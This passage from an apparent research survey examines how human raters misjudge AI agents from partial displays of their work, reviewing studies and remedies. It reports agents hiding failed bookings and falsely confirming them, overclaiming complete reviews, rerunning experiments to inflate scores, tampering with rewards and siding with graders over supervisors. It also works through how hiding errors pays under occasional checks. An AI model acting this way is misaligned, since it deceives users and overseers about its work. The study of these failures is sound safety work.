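|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection neglect | Yes, if the visible part is better than the rest | Yes, where it influences what raters see | Many do | Yes | Exploitable; shown in trained models, but disputed |
| Censorship bias, limit hides high values | No, it lowers scores for good work | Not to its advantage | Yes | No | Not exploitable; inferred from human experiments |
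| Censorship bias, limit hides low values | Yes, but only among failures | Yes, by failing badly | Yes | Possibly | Weakly exploitable; conjecture |
| Weak suspicion of silence | Yes | Yes, by omitting failures | Many do | Yes | Exploitable; shown in trained models, with simulated users |
| Gap filling | Yes, when the agent skipped a step | Yes, by reporting the step's usual result | Yes, with films and stories | Yes | Exploitable; inferred from human experiments |
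| Outcome bias | Yes, when luck favours worse work | Only by taking risks | Yes | Only if the risk usually pays off | Exploitable for some risks; conjecture |
| Neglect of circumstances | Seldom, if raters compare attempts at the same task | Only by making the task easier | Many do | Possibly | Mostly not exploitable; conjecture |
| Credit for visible effort | Yes | Yes, by padding | Probably | Yes | Exploitable; shown in trained models, for length |

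"Shown" means a trained model behaved this way and received more reward for it. "Inferred" means the verdict follows from how people behave in experiments, but nobody has confirmed it by training an agent. A conjecture depends on at least one step that no experiment supports.

The verdict on visible effort relies on a 2023 study by Singhal and colleagues, as summarised in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). In that study, a model trained to score well on a reward model, which had been trained on StackExchange votes, wrote long answers of lower quality. Length is only one sign of effort, and it is still a guess that progress messages or lists of checks work the same way.

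### Errors that are hard to exploit

When a record hides how good the best work was, as in Feiler's experiments on employees, raters score good work too low. An agent can't raise its score this way. But if the record shows only that the agent finished, work far beyond the requirement scores no higher than work that just meets it, so training gives the agent no reason to do more than is required.

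A limit that hides low values, such as a test tool that stops at the first failure, is slightly more dangerous. The agent still gets its best rating by passing every test, but on tasks it can't fully solve, it has little reason to reduce the number of failures. Its work could therefore get worse without its ratings changing.

Outcome bias mostly rewards luck, which the agent doesn't control. But an agent can exploit it by taking risks that usually turn out well, such as skipping backups. Suppose raters give 4 out of 5 to a careful run, 4.2 to a faster run without a backup, and 1 to a run that lost the user's data. Skipping backups then scores higher on average if it loses data in fewer than one run in sixteen.

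Ignoring a task's difficulty matters less in training than in choosing between agents. When raters compare two attempts at the same task, the difficulty is the same for both, so ignoring it favours neither. An agent could still gain by making its own task easier, for example by writing easy tests for its code. No experiment seems to have shown that agents learn to do this from raters.

### Training that made wrong answers convincing

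Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF teaches a model to mislead people. They used two small models from 2023, far weaker than current ones. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. Thirty-five evaluators judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. They saw outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which.

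The question-answering model had two training runs. One used a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. The other used a reward model trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the outputs of two models.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the share of outputs people approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
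| Share of judgements that were wrong, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs people accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares wrong answers with wrong answers. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness barely improved in any run and fell by 1.8 points with the general reward.

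The evaluators had the information they needed to catch the errors, but only three minutes to use it. A passage was about 5,000 tokens long, or somewhere under 4,000 words, which takes most people about 15 minutes to read. Most of the passage was therefore effectively off screen, and evaluators had to trust the quotations in the argument. After training, the model invented more convincing evidence and made more consistent arguments. The evaluators weren't taking less care than before, since they used the full three minutes for both versions of the model.

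The programmers usually ran a few simple tests of their own, and the trained model's wrong programs often passed all of them. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear layout made its error easy to find. Approving a program after three or four simple tests is a form of selection neglect, because such tests aren't a fair sample of the inputs the program has to handle.

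None of these evaluators had trained the models they judged. The task-specific reward was based on the judgements of other people, who had no time limit, so the errors that the model learned to exploit must have been common to both groups, as the third test requires. In the programming run, no person rated the programs during training. The reward was whether a program passed the two easiest tests, which Wen and colleagues chose because their evaluators tended to write easy tests. The run shows what happens when a reward resembles raters' habits, but the researchers built that resemblance into the reward themselves.

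For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness and had people judge the results on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose slightly or fell. People's acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less than it had with the flawed rewards. The programming comparison is fairly well controlled, because the reward still came from tests and the only change was that a program had to pass all of them. For question answering, the new reward also ignored the argument, so training did not encourage the model to argue well. Evaluators often found its arguments unconvincing and chose "I'm not sure".

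The findings are disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. They corrected one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims. In their post about the review, they call their counter-evidence "not comprehensive", but they don't think the original results reveal much about how far ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead.

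Their criticism concerns how the models came to produce misleading outputs, so the study is weak evidence about how often normal training would produce them. It is still useful evidence about what fools evaluators under time pressure, because people did accept more of the trained models' wrong answers. Carroll also jointly led the study by Williams and colleagues, which had cited these results in support of its own, so the criticism doesn't come from someone who dismisses the risk.

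### False bookings

Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model released in 2024, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. In one setting, a user asked for help booking a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to rate the model poorly when it mentioned the error.

The trained model stopped mentioning that the booking had failed. Sometimes it falsely said that the booking had succeeded, and sometimes it carried on as though it had never tried to book. It also questioned whether the user should make the trip at all. Carrying on as though nothing had happened exploits raters' weak suspicion of what an agent leaves out. A false confirmation works more simply, because the rater only has to believe a plain statement and doesn't have to fill any gaps.

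When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the false confirmations stopped, but the trained model more often steered users away from booking. Both behaviors helped it avoid bad ratings, but the second was harder to detect because doubts about a trip can be good advice.

In a separate setting with therapy-style conversations, just 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else. An agent can therefore exploit an error that few raters make, if it can tell which raters make it. No user can see a missing error message, so in that case the agent doesn't need to pick its targets.

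The study had no real users, and the researchers' prompts determined how the simulated ones would react, so the experiment assumed that raters make the error. It is good evidence that training would produce behaviour that exploits the error. Larger models of that period, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar problems.

Two later studies partly fill that gap. In *RLHS* (2025), people asked a chatbot about products, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot immediately. When the chatbot had been trained with ordinary RLHF, satisfaction fell sharply once people learned how their purchases had turned out. Their first ratings had depended partly on facts they couldn't yet see. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of top ratings to more than 80%, while four kinds of misleading language became more common in a marketplace test. One was paltering, which means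 creating a false impression with true statements. An agent that reports only its successful tests is also paltering, and selection neglect leads raters to overlook the missing results.

### When a model learns to please its grader

An agent trained with automated graders can learn habits that it later uses on people. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. The first tasks rewarded flattery, and a later one let a model gain credit by altering a checklist of its work out of sight. Some models later tampered with their own reward, though Williams and colleagues note that this was very rare and that the training sequence had been carefully constructed.

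Lang and colleagues cite this work, along with that of Wen and colleagues, as evidence for deceptive inflation, but this work supports only part of that idea. The experiment suggests that an agent can generalise from small tricks to larger ones, so it doesn't have to discover each trick by accident during training. It doesn't show that human raters would have rewarded any of the tricks, because the researchers themselves built the flaws into the rewards.

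In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, without the safety training that the released model received. They trained copies of each version on one of two sets of invented documents. One set implied that the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

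| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version was much more sensitive to what it believed the grader rewarded. The tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose across 14 coding evaluations, though its strength varied between evaluations.

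If a current model held similar beliefs about human raters, the fourth test would be easier to pass. A model that expects raters to skim could write for skimmers without learning by trial and error that this works. This is conjecture, because the experiment used automated graders and o3 is no longer a current model.

### Misleading reports from current agents

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) measured how twelve recent models report work they haven't finished. The agents had to review a set of files, such as the code of a payments service or a collection of mathematical proofs, and state what their review had covered. All the files fitted within each model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. The researchers counted a file as covered if even one line unique to it had reached the agent.

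By this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of the incomplete runs, the report was misleading, because it either claimed a full review or didn't disclose the gap. Models misled in noticeably different ways:

| Model | Incomplete runs out of 100 | Admitted the gap | Did not mention the gap | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
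| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 | 24% | 66% | 10% |

The last three columns are shares of the incomplete runs. Distrusting reports that don't mention coverage would protect a rater well against Grok's reports but would hardly help with Fable's, which usually contained an explicit false claim.

The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. A rater who believed the false claim would be much too confident that files with no reported defects had none.

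These rates don't describe ordinary use. Smyth and colleagues made the reviews demanding because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they used only five scenarios. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe overselling in 1.8% of real coding sessions. That figure leaves out milder cases, so it isn't directly comparable with Smyth and colleagues' rates, but it makes it unlikely that most everyday reports are seriously misleading.

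### What causes overstated reports

Smyth and colleagues didn't have people rate the reports, so the experiment can't show that misleading reports score better or that raters taught agents to write them. The same caution applies to *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI that gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a better training method. Both models reran nearly identical experiments, which let chance make their methods look better, and reported the inflated results. Fable 5 had described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention its reruns in its write-up.

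Both models had recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the reruns. Owen and Bye still say it is unclear how far the behaviour reflects deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. Even if the models were cheating, they could have learned to do so from automated scoring that rewards a high score however they get it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that a model may learn to misrepresent its actions from deceptive text in its original training data, or by tricking fallible graders during reinforcement learning. To reduce such behaviour, OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. After this training, GPT-5's rate of deceptive answers was 17% on such coding tasks, compared with 47% for o3, and 11% when browsing tools were broken, compared with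 61% for o3.

This suggests that rewards can greatly reduce false reports, but it doesn't show what originally caused them, and the two models also differed in other ways. The improvement may not extend far beyond the kind of task it came from. In Smyth and colleagues' experiment, the three GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released later, misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Those reviews were feasible but tedious, so a model that had learned to admit failure on impossible tasks might not have done the same on them.

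An agent can also give a false report without intending to deceive. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) tested an agent on business software that rejected badly formed requests but accepted poor decisions. The agent almost always reported success and seemed unaware of its mistakes. The paper suggests that training on code teaches agents to treat a program that runs without errors as a finished task. A rater who made the same assumption would accept the report, but that doesn't mean the rater's error caused the agent's.

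An agent's false report is harder to blame on ignorance if the agent corrects it as soon as someone asks. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay from Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt writes that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often stopped early on hard tasks and claimed to have finished. When asked directly whether it had completed the full instructions, the model typically replied at once that it hadn't. The question may have prompted it to check for the first time, so this doesn't prove that it knew when it wrote the report. Greenblatt guesses that reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to check rewarded models for skipping the difficult parts without saying so. The essay relies mainly on Greenblatt's own experience with unusually difficult work.

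Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations that involve training. Raters or graders may have preferred reports that claimed completeness to reports that admitted a gap, which would count as exploitation under the four tests. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did the work they reported. In that case raters would have made no mistake, but training would not have separated doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference would have appeared only when the work became tedious.

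An agent could also report something false without having been rewarded for misleading people. It may repeat a false claim from a subagent, another agent to which it delegated part of the task. It may also write its report from its plan instead of its actions, which would fit the drift towards plans that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich observed.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by training two copies of the same agent on the same tasks. One copy's raters would see only its final report, and the other's would also see a reliable account of what it had done. Suppose 20% of reports are false before training. If the share rises to 45% with the first group of raters and falls to 15% with the second, the 30-point difference comes from what the first group couldn't see. If it rises to 45% with both, training still caused the increase, but not through raters' mistaken beliefs about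 unseen steps. If it stays at 20% with both, the false reports were caused by something before this training. The closest comparison is the true-correctness run by Wen and colleagues, which used small models, a different reward and a now-disputed training setup.

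## Measuring and correcting what raters believe

A team has to ask raters about particular hidden facts and compare their answers with the full record, because a score doesn't show what the rater thought had happened off screen. The procedure below combines methods from the experiments described earlier, but nobody appears to have published a complete run of it with people who rate agents.

1. Write down the display rule, including who or what decides each omission.
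2. List the hidden facts that would change a score, such as whether the agent ran the tests.
3. Draw a random sample of trajectories. Have one group of raters score them from the normal display and another group score them from the full record.
4. Once the first group has given its scores, ask those raters how probable each hidden fact is, and reward accurate answers.
5. Compare their answers with the truth, separating the gaps that the agent controls from those it doesn't.

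A written display rule is complete if a colleague could use it to reproduce exactly what the rater saw from the full record. Part of the rule will usually fail this test, because the agent decides what goes into its self-report and sometimes into the log. The rule should mark those parts as the agent's choice.

Questions about the hidden facts need careful wording. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported "Done." But the pull request was following another branch, so the user didn't get what they had asked for. In this case, it would be better to ask whether the changes reached the pull request than whether the agent pushed them, because the correct answer to the second question is yes and doesn't reveal the problem.

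Some important facts are also rare. Of the 355,942 actions in the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed, only 1,148 looked like irreversible commands, such as deleting a directory and everything in it. A team that cares about these should add trajectories that contain them, then weight the results to account for the extra cases.

The full-record group shows how raters score the same work when they know what happened. These raters need enough time to read the whole record, or they too will be judging from partial information. The two groups must be different people, because raters who have already seen a step can't judge the work as if they hadn't.

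Asking raters about hidden facts can change the scores the questions are meant to explain. The questions may make raters think of steps they would have overlooked, as Enke's reminder did, and raters will expect them from the second trajectory onwards. Comparing these scores with those from a group that is never asked the questions would show how large this effect is. Some questions should be about steps that did happen, so that raters can't treat every question as a hint that something is missing.

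One way to reward accuracy is to penalise the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, which counts as 1 if the fact holds and 0 if it doesn't. A rater who gives an 85% probability that the tests ran gets a penalty of 0.02 if they did and 0.72 if they didn't. Raters minimise their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe.

Establishing the truth can be the hardest part. Some facts are easy to establish, and Smyth and colleagues could check mechanically whether any text from a file reached the agent. For other facts, an automatic check may follow its rule correctly and still mislead. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) found this problem in an audit of automatic detectors on artificial arithmetic and chemistry tasks. Similarly, a detector that searches a log for the test command would count a run as tested even if it crashed before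 the first test.

People should therefore check a sample of the automatic labels without knowing what the detector or the raters concluded. This seems uncommon. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which examines papers written by AI research agents, found no earlier study that compared verdicts on such agents' honesty with blinded human labels, claim by claim.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Raters score each of 200 trajectories on a 100-point scale, using a display that doesn't show whether the agent ran the tests. On average, they estimate an 85% probability that it did. The full records show that it ran them in 120 trajectories, or 60%.

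If the 200 trajectories are a random sample, the standard error of that share is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 53% to 67%. The raters' 85% is well outside it, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap.

The team also needs to know how much the step is worth. It could show full-record raters two copies of the same trajectory, one with the test run and one without, and give each rater only one copy. Suppose the copy with the tests scores 8 points higher on average. The mistaken belief then inflates ratings by

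(0.85 − 0.60) × 8 = 2 points

The uncertainty about the true share alone gives a range of about 1.5 to 2.5 points. The calculation also assumes that raters deduct points in proportion to their doubt, so a rater who thinks there is a 50% chance of a test run deducts 4 points. A rater who treats an 85% chance as certain would deduct nothing, and the inflation would be larger.

The two groups' scores provide a check. If the display group scores the work 3 points higher than the full-record group, beliefs about the tests account for 2 of those points and something else accounts for the remaining point.

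The average can hide an important difference between causes. Suppose the viewer cut the log in 120 of the trajectories, and the agent chose what to log in the other 80.

| Why the tests are missing from the display | Trajectories | Raters' average belief | True share with tests run | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The viewer cut the log | 120 | 85% | 75% | 0.8 points |
| The agent chose what to log | 80 | 85% | 37.5% | 3.8 points |
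| All | 200 | 85% | 60% | 2.0 points |

Subtracting 2 points from every score would correct the overall average but leave the agent-controlled cases 1.8 points too high and the others 1.2 points too low. Raters who said 75% or 37.5% in the right cases would have an average penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for raters who always said 85%.

For training, the agent's possible gain from hiding skipped tests matters more than the average inflation. An agent that openly skips the tests loses 8 points. If it hides that it skipped them, a rater who is 85% sure the tests ran deducts only 15% of 8, or 1.2 points. Hiding this gains the agent 6.8 points, more than three times the average inflation.

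These figures apply only to the agent the team tested. In Smyth and colleagues' experiment, 59% to 96% of incomplete reviews had misleading reports, depending on the model, so a belief that is nearly right about one agent could be badly wrong about another. The team would have to repeat the measurement whenever it changes the agent or the display.

### Remedies before and during rating

The table compares ways to make raters' beliefs more accurate or to rely on those beliefs less. Most of the evidence comes from people doing tasks other than judging agents, or from models.

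| Remedy | Best evidence so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask what is missing | Less overconfidence in two quiz experiments | An extra question for each rating |
| Explain the display rule | Good corrections when the rule was exact and simple | Rater training, and a rule that someone can state |
| Give feedback on past errors | Error almost gone after repeated play in a disclosure game | A reliable answer for each case used |
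| Check random full records | Savings from mixing cheap and good labels in text classification | Full review of every checked trajectory |
| Link claims to actions | No clear gain in accuracy in one small study | Extra software and records |
| Rate after the consequences | Better shopping advice in a test with people | Waiting for consequences or simulating them |
| Inspect the environment | More harm found by model judges | Computing costs and more false alarms |

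Asking raters what they don't know is the easiest remedy to try. In *Known unknowns* (2017), Walters, Fernbach and colleagues tested this with general-knowledge questions. In one experiment, 254 people answered eight four-option questions and stated how confident they were. Some first wrote down two pieces of missing information that would have helped. Others gave two reasons why an option they had rejected might be right.

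Overconfidence is average confidence minus the percentage of correct answers. It was 23.5 percentage points without a prompt, 15.5 after people listed unknowns and 17.2 after they argued for another option. Listing unknowns mainly lowered people's confidence, while arguing for another option left their confidence unchanged but helped them get more answers right. A rater might benefit from doing both, first noting what the log doesn't show and then describing how bad work could have produced the same log.

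In a later experiment with 250 people, overconfidence fell from 5.5 to 0.8 percentage points when they listed unknowns. Confidence fell mainly on topics where people had been overconfident, such as the calories in food, and hardly changed on others. This matters because a prompt that made raters doubt everything could make them too suspicious, which also distorts training. However, the difference between topics was only marginally reliable, and practice may have contributed to the drop in overconfidence because everyone answered the prompted questions second.

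Walters and colleagues expect the prompt to work only for unknowns that a person can recognise when asked. In their example, someone judging whether a country has nuclear weapons won't list enriched uranium as missing if they don't know the weapons need it. Similarly, a rater who has never heard of redirected error messages won't list them, so new raters may need a checklist, while a question may be enough for experienced engineers.

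Explaining the display rule works best for gaps the agent doesn't control. A team can tell raters that the viewer removes everything after line 200, and López-Pérez and colleagues' urn experiment suggests that people can use an exact rule if the correction is easy. An agent's choices about what to report follow no such rule, so the closest a team can come is to give raters a frequency, such as how often the agent omits failures. Receivers in the disclosure game didn't improve when they saw such figures.

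Feedback on individual cases worked much better in that game, but raters may get it slowly. Suppose a rater scores 30 trajectories a day, the gap occurs in 40% of them, and the team checks 5% of all trajectories in full. The rater then gets a useful correction 0.6 times a day on average, so five corrections take more than eight working days. By then the developers may have changed the agent. Raters would get this feedback faster if the team saved up checked cases and showed them together before rating begins.

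### How many full records to check

Lang and colleagues suggest combining expensive ratings based on full observations with cheap ones based on partial observations. They cite *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) on the trade-off between the two. Mallen and Belrose trained language models on questions about text, each with two possible answers. They set the price of a correct label at $1 and that of an unreliable one, produced by a much smaller model, at 10 cents.

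With a budget of $64 or less, it was best to buy only cheap labels. With $256 to $512, it was best to buy many cheap labels and some good ones, and from $1,024, only good ones. Mixing worked best at the middle budgets because the model learns most of what it can from cheap labels before the money runs out, and good labels then improve it further.

These amounts won't carry over to agents. The unreliable labels came from a model, not from people who misread a display, and the texts stayed the same throughout. An agent in training can change its behaviour to exploit errors in cheap ratings, so those ratings may become less accurate over time.

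The way a developer combines the two kinds of rating also matters. In the graphics-card example, a rater with 10% suspicion values a silent log at 0.4 and an error message at −4, while a full check would value a hidden failure at −5. Suppose the developer simply averages the scores, and raters check a share q of the hidden failures. Hiding errors stops paying when

0.4 × (1 − q) − 5 × q < −4

This requires q to be above 81%. If raters check only 10%, each discovered case would need an extra penalty of about 39 points to remove the incentive to hide failures. Occasional checks are therefore a weak deterrent when raters score a hidden failure they discover only slightly below a visible one.

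Mallen and Belrose trained the model on the cheap labels first and then on the good ones, rather than averaging them. A reward model trained in this order might learn from the checked cases to recognise hidden failures in trajectories that nobody checked, provided it can read the full trajectory. That would need far fewer checks, but nobody seems to have tried it with raters of agents.

Mallen and Belrose also tried buying good labels only for the texts the model was least certain about, which helped at some budgets. Checking only the judgments that raters are least certain about would miss their confident mistakes, such as a firm belief that the robot hand is holding the ball, so at least some checks should be random.

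### Changing the evidence

Software can link each claim in a self-report to the action behind it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich mention tools that create these links while the agent writes its report. Adding them afterwards is harder. In their study, simple matching rules produced only 45% of the verdicts on claims, and most of the rest came from the language model that later failed their hand check.

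A link can help a reviewer find evidence, but it doesn't show that the evidence is good enough. In the wrong-branch case, a link from "Done" to the push command would have led to a real push, but to the wrong branch. Links also don't help reviewers find failures that the report never mentions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested an interface that linked requirements to supporting material, and it did not clearly improve accuracy.

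Raters can sometimes wait for consequences instead of guessing at them. *RLHS* tests a version of this called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. During training, a simulated shopper talks to a chatbot and decides whether to buy. A language model then simulates what happens next, such as the shopper finding that the new television lacks 8K resolution, and the rating comes only after that. An imperfect simulation can still help, because the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by making its advice sound better.

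The researchers then had 200 people use either a chatbot trained in this way or one trained on immediate ratings, in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the chatbot twice, before and after those who bought a product learned whether it met their requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
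| True utility, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

True utility is −1 if the product bought fails the requirement, 0 if nothing is bought, and otherwise the lowest price that would have met the requirement divided by the price paid. People who rated the chatbots immediately could hardly tell them apart, although one gave much worse advice. This is strong evidence against relying on immediate ratings for this kind of task.

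The evidence is weaker for ratings from people, because a language model supplied all the ratings used in training. The method also works only if the hidden fact has a consequence that someone will notice. A missing product feature soon becomes obvious, but code can work for months even though the agent never tested it. The researchers acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for long processes with many stages.

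Some consequences are already present in the files, accounts or settings that the agent changed. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) had language models look for harm done by computer-using agents. One judge read the agent's trajectory and final message. Another inspected only the environment, using read-only tools. The researchers imagine an agent that emails a presentation to the requested group. The log looks routine, and only checking the group's membership reveals that it includes an outsider.

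Across three sets of tasks, both judges gave a verdict on 127 cases of real harm. Both caught 66, only the environment judge caught 33, only the trajectory judge caught 10, and both missed 18. Counting a case as harmful when either judge said so would have caught 86%, compared with 60% for the trajectory judge alone. It would also have increased false alarms on 86 harmless cases from 6 to 15. Each inspection by GPT-4.1 cost about 51 cents.

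Giving one judge both kinds of evidence worked less well than hoped. On the 150 cases in one set of tasks, that judge used its tools about 13 times per case, compared with 24 for the judge that saw only the environment. A model given an account of what happened seems to check less for itself. People might do the same, so it would be sensible to have a rater inspect the result before reading the agent's report, or to give the two jobs to different people.

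Inspecting the environment can't answer every question. The environment judge missed a deletion because it couldn't tell a deleted file from one that had never existed. A snapshot from before the run would have shown that the file had existed. A test run may also leave nothing behind, so in the worked example the team would still need a log that the agent can't edit.

### Correcting ratings after the fact

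If developers know what raters believed, they can keep the ratings unchanged and interpret them differently during training. Suppose a rater praises the robot hand in front of the ball because they think it is holding the ball. Standard RLHF treats the praise as approval of a hand in front of a ball, while belief-aware training treats it as approval of grasping, which is what the rater meant.

Standard RLHF treats the return a rater perceives as the true return. Belief-aware RLHF looks for true returns that would produce the observed ratings when averaged according to the rater's beliefs. Lang and colleagues tested it on four versions of their software-installation examples, all with a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew exactly.

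| Setting | Standard RLHF | Belief-aware training | Best available action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA works half the time; 50% suspicion of hidden errors | Hides errors | Hides errors | No |
| CUDA works one time in ten; 90% suspicion | Tries CUDA openly | Stops after the drivers | Yes |
| NumPy works half the time; rater 90% sure that silence means success | Stops after Python | Installs NumPy with default logging | Yes |
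| NumPy works half the time; rater 10% sure that silence means success | Installs NumPy with verbose logging | Installs NumPy with default logging | Yes |

The last column refers to belief-aware training, which found the best action in three of the four cases. Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the CUDA case to luck, because the ratings didn't contain enough information to guarantee it. In that case, the rater still underrates the correct behaviour by 5.4 points, so a team using this method can't judge its success by whether raw ratings go up.

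More data won't fix the failure in the first row, because a successful installation produces the same message whether or not the agent was hiding errors. Suppose a rater who sees the message thinks these two histories are equally likely and values the display at 11. The true values could both be 11, or they could be 1 for a success with open logging and 21 for a success with errors hidden. Both pairs average 11 and so produce identical ratings, but an agent trained on the second pair would learn to hide errors.

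Lang and colleagues use the term "ambiguity" for the differences that no rating can reveal. A change in the true returns is part of the ambiguity if it averages to zero on every display and could come from some reward for individual states. In the NumPy example there is no ambiguity, so perfect ratings determine the true returns up to a constant. In another example, some of the returns that fit the ratings lead to even worse behaviour than standard RLHF does, so knowing raters' beliefs doesn't guarantee an improvement. In the CUDA case, showing raters the full record of both kinds of success would determine the values, because the two histories would no longer look the same.

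Developers will never know raters' beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. How small depends on how clearly the displays differ in what they lead raters to believe. Suppose running the tests is really worth 8 points, and the developer is wrong about each belief by two percentage points:

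| | Rater's real beliefs that tests ran | Beliefs the developer assumes | Inferred value of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two very different displays | 93% and 7% | 95% and 5% | 7.6 points |
| Two similar displays | 58% and 52% | 60% and 50% | 4.8 points |

In the second row, the ratings differ by (0.58 − 0.52) × 8, or 0.48 points. The developer thinks the beliefs differ by 0.10 and divides by that, which gives 4.8 instead of 8. The theorem still holds, but the same small error distorts the estimate much more. Displays that leave raters with very different beliefs are therefore more useful for estimating what they value.

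The feature-based model from Lang and Forré does not require the developer to list whole histories. It assumes the developer knows which features, such as a security flaw in a piece of code, the rater believes are present. The developer can then infer from the ratings how much the rater values each feature, and apply those values to the features that are actually present.

In one of their examples, a rater judges four pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. Because the rater never believes a flaw is present, the ratings can't show how bad the rater thinks flaws are, or even whether the rater dislikes them. Adding a piece of code with a flaw that the rater does notice solves the problem. If the rater gives 5 points to code that seems valid and −3 to code that seems valid but flawed, a flaw must be worth −8. The code with the missed flaw, which the rater gave 5, should therefore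 also score −3.

In this model, raters therefore don't have to catch every flaw, as long as the combinations of features they believe they have seen can be added and subtracted to produce every combination that really occurs. In practice, the sample should include easy examples of each kind of problem, even if most real cases are hard.

The developer still needs to know which features raters have in mind, or to have a substitute set. Lang and Forré prove that a substitute works if it can represent everything the true model can and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest using the internal representations of a capable language model. The developer would train a simple reward function to predict ratings from the language model's representation of what the rater saw, then apply it to the representation of the full trajectory.

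Modeling a rater's beliefs is fairly straightforward if the rater merely lacks information, because the model can read the same partial display. If the rater has the information but misunderstands it, the model must also reproduce the misunderstanding. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They describe these ideas as preliminary, and it is unclear whether a prompt that changes a model's answers also changes its internal representations in the right way.

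*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies a learning system that can't observe everything that matters, such as the user's goals or mood, and whose own beliefs are inexact. This is a different problem despite the similar name, and a developer can't use the paper's error bounds to learn what a rater believed about an agent's unseen steps.

### Trying this with real raters

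Neither Lang and colleagues nor Lang and Forré used human raters, so it is still unknown whether correcting for people's beliefs would produce better agents. The method also needs the beliefs raters used when they gave their scores. A rater who took the tests for granted when scoring, without thinking about them, might still give a sensible probability when asked. Correcting the score with that probability would remove too little from it.

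A team could test this without training anything. It could use half of the sampled trajectories to measure raters' beliefs and the value of each hidden step. For the other half, it would correct the display group's scores for those beliefs and compare them with the full-record group's scores. The team should also try subtracting the average inflation for each cause of a gap, such as 0.8 points when the viewer cut the log and 3.8 when the agent chose what to log. If this simpler correction works equally well, there is little reason to build a belief model for measurement.

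Training is a harder test because the agent can change its behavior in response to the correction. A fixed deduction for logs that mention no failures would be wrong as soon as the agent hid more or fewer of them. A convincing experiment would train one agent on ordinary ratings and another on corrected ones, then have new raters score both from full records. It would also repeat the belief measurements during training to check that the correction still fits the agent.
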